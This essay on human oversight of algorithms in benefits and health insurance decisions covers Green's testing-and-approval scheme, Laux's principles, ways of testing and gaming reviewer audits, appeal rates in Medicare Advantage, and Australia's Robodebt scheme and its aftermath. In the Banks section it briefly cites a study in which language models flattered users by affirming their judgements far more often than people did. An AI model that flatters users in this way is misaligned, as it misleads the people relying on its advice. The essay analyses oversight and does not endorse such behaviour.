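At the benefits office, adding up a claimant's income takes little discretion, but deciding whether she had a good reason to leave her last job takes a lot.

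If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find the main problems, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the system. The agency should assume that oversight will fail until the evidence shows otherwise, and it should explain how it will keep monitoring its staff after launch. In 2022, Green knew of no policy that required such a test in advance.

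In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses the report at a public meeting before it votes. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded to them, as they already do for new regulations.

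The scheme holds algorithms to a stricter standard than people, because where the evidence is unclear, people keep deciding and nobody has to show that they decide well. This default could lead to worse decisions, since most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm. Green replies that an agency which rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. A better answer would be to add a group of staff working without the algorithm to the trial, which would test both options on the same cases.

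### Planning for overseers who fail

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) agrees that agencies should produce evidence, but also wants to protect the public from the overseers. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies because democratic institutions are built on distrust. Elections, courts and limited terms of office all guard against the misuse of power. Laux derives six principles for human oversight from this idea.

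| Principle | A possible use in the benefits system | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The office shows that its reviewers catch errors | People may disagree about what counts as an error |
| Periodical mandates | A new auditor takes over every few years | The new auditor knows the system less well |
| Collective decisions | Three officials decide difficult cases together | Groups can amplify their members' mistakes |
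| Limited powers | Two separate bodies check each other's audits | Both need skilled staff |
| Accountability | Claimants can sue if oversight fails | They need to know how the oversight worked |
| Transparency | The office publishes its reviewers' test results | The public has to be able to understand them |

Rotation matters because an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to go easy on a client. Laux expects all six principles to improve overseers' incentives where they apply, but he is less sure that they will make overseers more competent, and rotation may make them less so.

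He also points out a limit to Green's demand for evidence. People can agree fairly easily that a safety system should prevent deaths, but they will find it much harder to agree on what refusal rate is fair. A report full of test results could therefore make the answer to a question of values look more certain than it is.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks that effective oversight depends on a reviewer's relationships with colleagues, with the system's developers and with the people her decisions affect, so it is not a skill she can apply in any setting. A clerk who is unsure about a claim might normally ask the person at the next desk, but she may see a precise-looking score and decide she doesn't need to. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with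 them.

That study concerned chatbots, so it is weak evidence about a clerk who sees a risk score. Banks's claim is also more a theory than a tested finding. But it matters for Green's experiments, because a laboratory test of one clerk at a time would miss any help she gets from other people. The office could run part of the trial at her normal desk, and also report a fault to the contractor to see how long a repair takes.

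### Four tests and how to cheat at them

An agency could be required to provide four kinds of evidence about its reviewers. Each is useful, but a manager who wanted a good result could distort it.

To seed errors, the office adds claims with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 out of 100, their true detection rate is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. If they catch 10 out of 25, the range is about 20 to 60 per cent, which is too wide to be much use. The office must also plant correct decisions.

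A manager could cheat on the test by planting obvious errors, warning staff, or giving them extra time on the day. The manager could also put errors in a fifth of the test cases, since people find more errors when errors are common. An outside body should therefore choose the cases and spread them through several months of ordinary work.

A reviewer who spends ten seconds on a complicated file cannot have read it, but her average time per case can hide this. If she spends ten seconds on half of her files and 5 minutes 50 seconds on the other half, her average is three minutes, which looks acceptable. She can also leave a file open without reading it. The office should publish the full spread of times and which documents she opened.

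An independent official can measure how often a clerk's overrides are right by reopening the overridden claims and establishing the correct answers. Suppose the algorithm makes 500 errors in a month. One clerk overrides only ten glaring errors and is right every time. Another corrects 200 errors but wrongly changes 190 correct decisions, so 51 per cent of her overrides are right. Either clerk would leave 490 errors, but the first gets a perfect score because the measure doesn't count the errors she let through. To find those, the official must also reopen a random sample of the recommendations she approved.

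In a blind second review, a second official decides a sample of claims without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. If the two often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong. Frequent agreement doesn't prove that they are right. If the office pays 80 per cent of claims, two officials who paid claims at random at that rate would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A manager could also raise the agreement rate by choosing easy files or by training both officials to make the same mistake. The second official should have more time and better evidence than the first, and should be able to telephone the claimant.

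The tests are more reliable when used together. If a manager tells staff to keep files open for longer, the staff's recorded times will improve, but they won't catch any more seeded errors.

### Cost, delay, capture and inattention

A trial with 100 wrong decisions and 400 correct ones, at 12 minutes each, would take 100 hours of staff time, or a sixth of the time that the benefits office's five reviewers have in a month. That seems reasonable for a system that will decide 120,000 claims a year, and Green would require such testing only for high-stakes uses.

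Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, raises a more basic problem of cost. An organisation that employed enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own would not need the machine. This is a good argument against promising a full review of every case, but not against reviewing a well-chosen minority, which can correct many errors at a much lower cost.

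Delay can also harm claimants. If a new algorithm would reduce wrong decisions from 700 to 500 a month, a six-month approval process would allow 1,200 avoidable errors. But if the algorithm would raise them from 500 to 700, the same delay would prevent 1,200. Nobody knows in advance whether the algorithm will reduce errors, so the office could test it on real claims while staff continue to decide them without seeing its output. The office would then learn how the algorithm performs without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

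Capture is harder to prevent. The vendor usually knows the most about the system and may design the tests, while the agency has often committed money and its reputation to the project before the tests begin. Rotating auditors and choosing test cases independently would help, but only if there are enough qualified auditors who do not depend on the industry for work.

The public may also pay little attention. American health insurers recently had to start publishing how often they refuse requests for treatment. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that the figures were hard to locate and interpret. Insurers used different formats and did not have to say how many requests each percentage was based on. The paper adds that intermediaries can collect and explain such data. Public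 review of algorithms would probably work the same way, with journalists and claimants' groups reading reports that most citizens never open. Those readers would need the full numbers in a standard format.

Even an attentive public may approve a system that treats an unpopular minority badly. People on benefits are rarely a majority of voters, so they also need their own way to challenge decisions.

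### How few mistakes appeals correct

Suppose an office wrongly refuses payments to 500 people. If 10 per cent of them appeal and 80 per cent of those win, appeals correct 40 of the refusals and leave 460 people without money they are owed.

The small number of appeals matters much more than the 20 per cent of appeals that fail. If every appeal succeeded, the office would correct only ten more cases, whereas it would correct 40 more if the share of people who appealed doubled to 20 per cent. The people who do appeal may also be those who understand the letter, have someone to advise them and can manage without the money for a few weeks.

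American data show a similar pattern. Most people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, need their insurer's approval before they receive some kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports how many of these requests insurers refused and how many refusals they later partly or fully reversed. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives figures for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers.

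| Requests | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, selected services, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% |

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests. Patients and their doctors did not appeal about 3.6 million of these refusals. The share of those that were wrong is unknown, but if a quarter were, that would be about 900,000 mistakes, more than twice the number of refusals reversed on appeal.

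A successful appeal does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document. Reversal rates also vary by service. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), insurers reversed 36 per cent of contested refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent of those for inpatient rehabilitation. None of these figures separates decisions that involved an algorithm from those that did not.

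They can still show a regulator where to look. HHS OIG found that naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the nursing facility requests and refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. The inspector general concluded that some patients had been refused care they needed, and was concerned about those who never appealed.

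KFF's newest figures show that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of contested refusals of non-urgent requests in 2025, a lower rate than in earlier figures. The drop does not establish that the insurers' first decisions improved, because the new figures cover fewer insurers and KFF calculated the average differently. The equivalent rates were 47 per cent in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43 per cent for insurance sold through the federal marketplace.

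One possible reason for the gap is that Medicare Advantage insurers must automatically send any appeal they reject to an independent reviewer. The other two programmes have no such step. The inspector general has suggested that insurers may look more carefully at an appeal when they know an outsider will check it. Automatic review also helps patients who would have given up after losing once, but not those who never appealed.

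### When people must disprove a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, introduced in 2016, shows why it matters what happens to people who do not respond. It tried to recover overpaid benefits by averaging people's incomes, according to HR Career's *Robodebt report prompts change*. The system spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the system treated the difference as evidence of a debt.

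Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in total, even though she owes nothing.

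To prove it, she would need payslips that might be several years old, from an employer that might no longer exist. If she didn't reply, perhaps because the letter went to an old address, the debt would stand. Michigan's MIDAS system handled a failure to reply in much the same way.

This makes the problem with appeals worse. If the government sent false debts to 500 people, and again 10 per cent objected and 80 per cent of those succeeded, 460 people would have to repay money they did not owe. If the government had to obtain the payslips before it claimed a debt, these people would not have to pay, even if they did nothing. Since most people do not appeal, who bears the burden of proof decides the outcome for most of them.

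The scheme affected more than 400,000 people and was linked to several suicides, according to Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of Australia's parliament. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was unlawful. Putting it right cost taxpayers about A$2 billion, according to Santow and Sacher (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney. Green's first stage could have prevented much of this. Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, and a trial on a few hundred old claims with complete payslips would have exposed this.

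### What Australia has changed since

The government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. But it promised only to consider a law on automated decisions and a body to audit them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, carried out 25 of the 26 recommendations it was responsible for within a year, according to the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*. The unfinished one concerned the matching of the agency's data with the tax office's, where Robodebt's errors began.

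A new tribunal began hearing appeals in October 2024. Its members must report systemic problems they notice, and it publishes significant decisions, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. If the tribunal reports the averaging error behind one woman's debt, as well as cancelling the debt, her appeal could help everybody who received the same kind of letter.

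Victims are due further compensation from a class action. The lawyers expected to begin payments before the end of 2026, and the government is exempting the money from tax and benefit income tests, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

Automation has also spread to other services. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has set how much support older people receive, using information that human assessors collect. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened, and the tool then assigned them less support. The assessors could not override it. The health department has received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors use their own judgement, but the lower house had not yet approved it when iTnews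 published the article.

A separate bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations" about disability support, including decisions that involve discretion. Green's scheme would normally leave such decisions to people. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warns that the bill would also make automated decisions harder to review, which would weaken appeals. Santow and Sacher want the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate.

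People cannot easily challenge automation they don't know about. In January 2026, Australia's information commissioner reported that only four of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so.

Carney concludes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better and may help with systemic harms, though this is untested. He thinks they do little about the more powerful structural causes.

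Three years after the Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, Australia still did not have one. In mid-2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies. Chaney did not wait for it and on 7 September introduced a bill to create a mandatory one, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* says that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, and that the government has still not committed to such safeguards.
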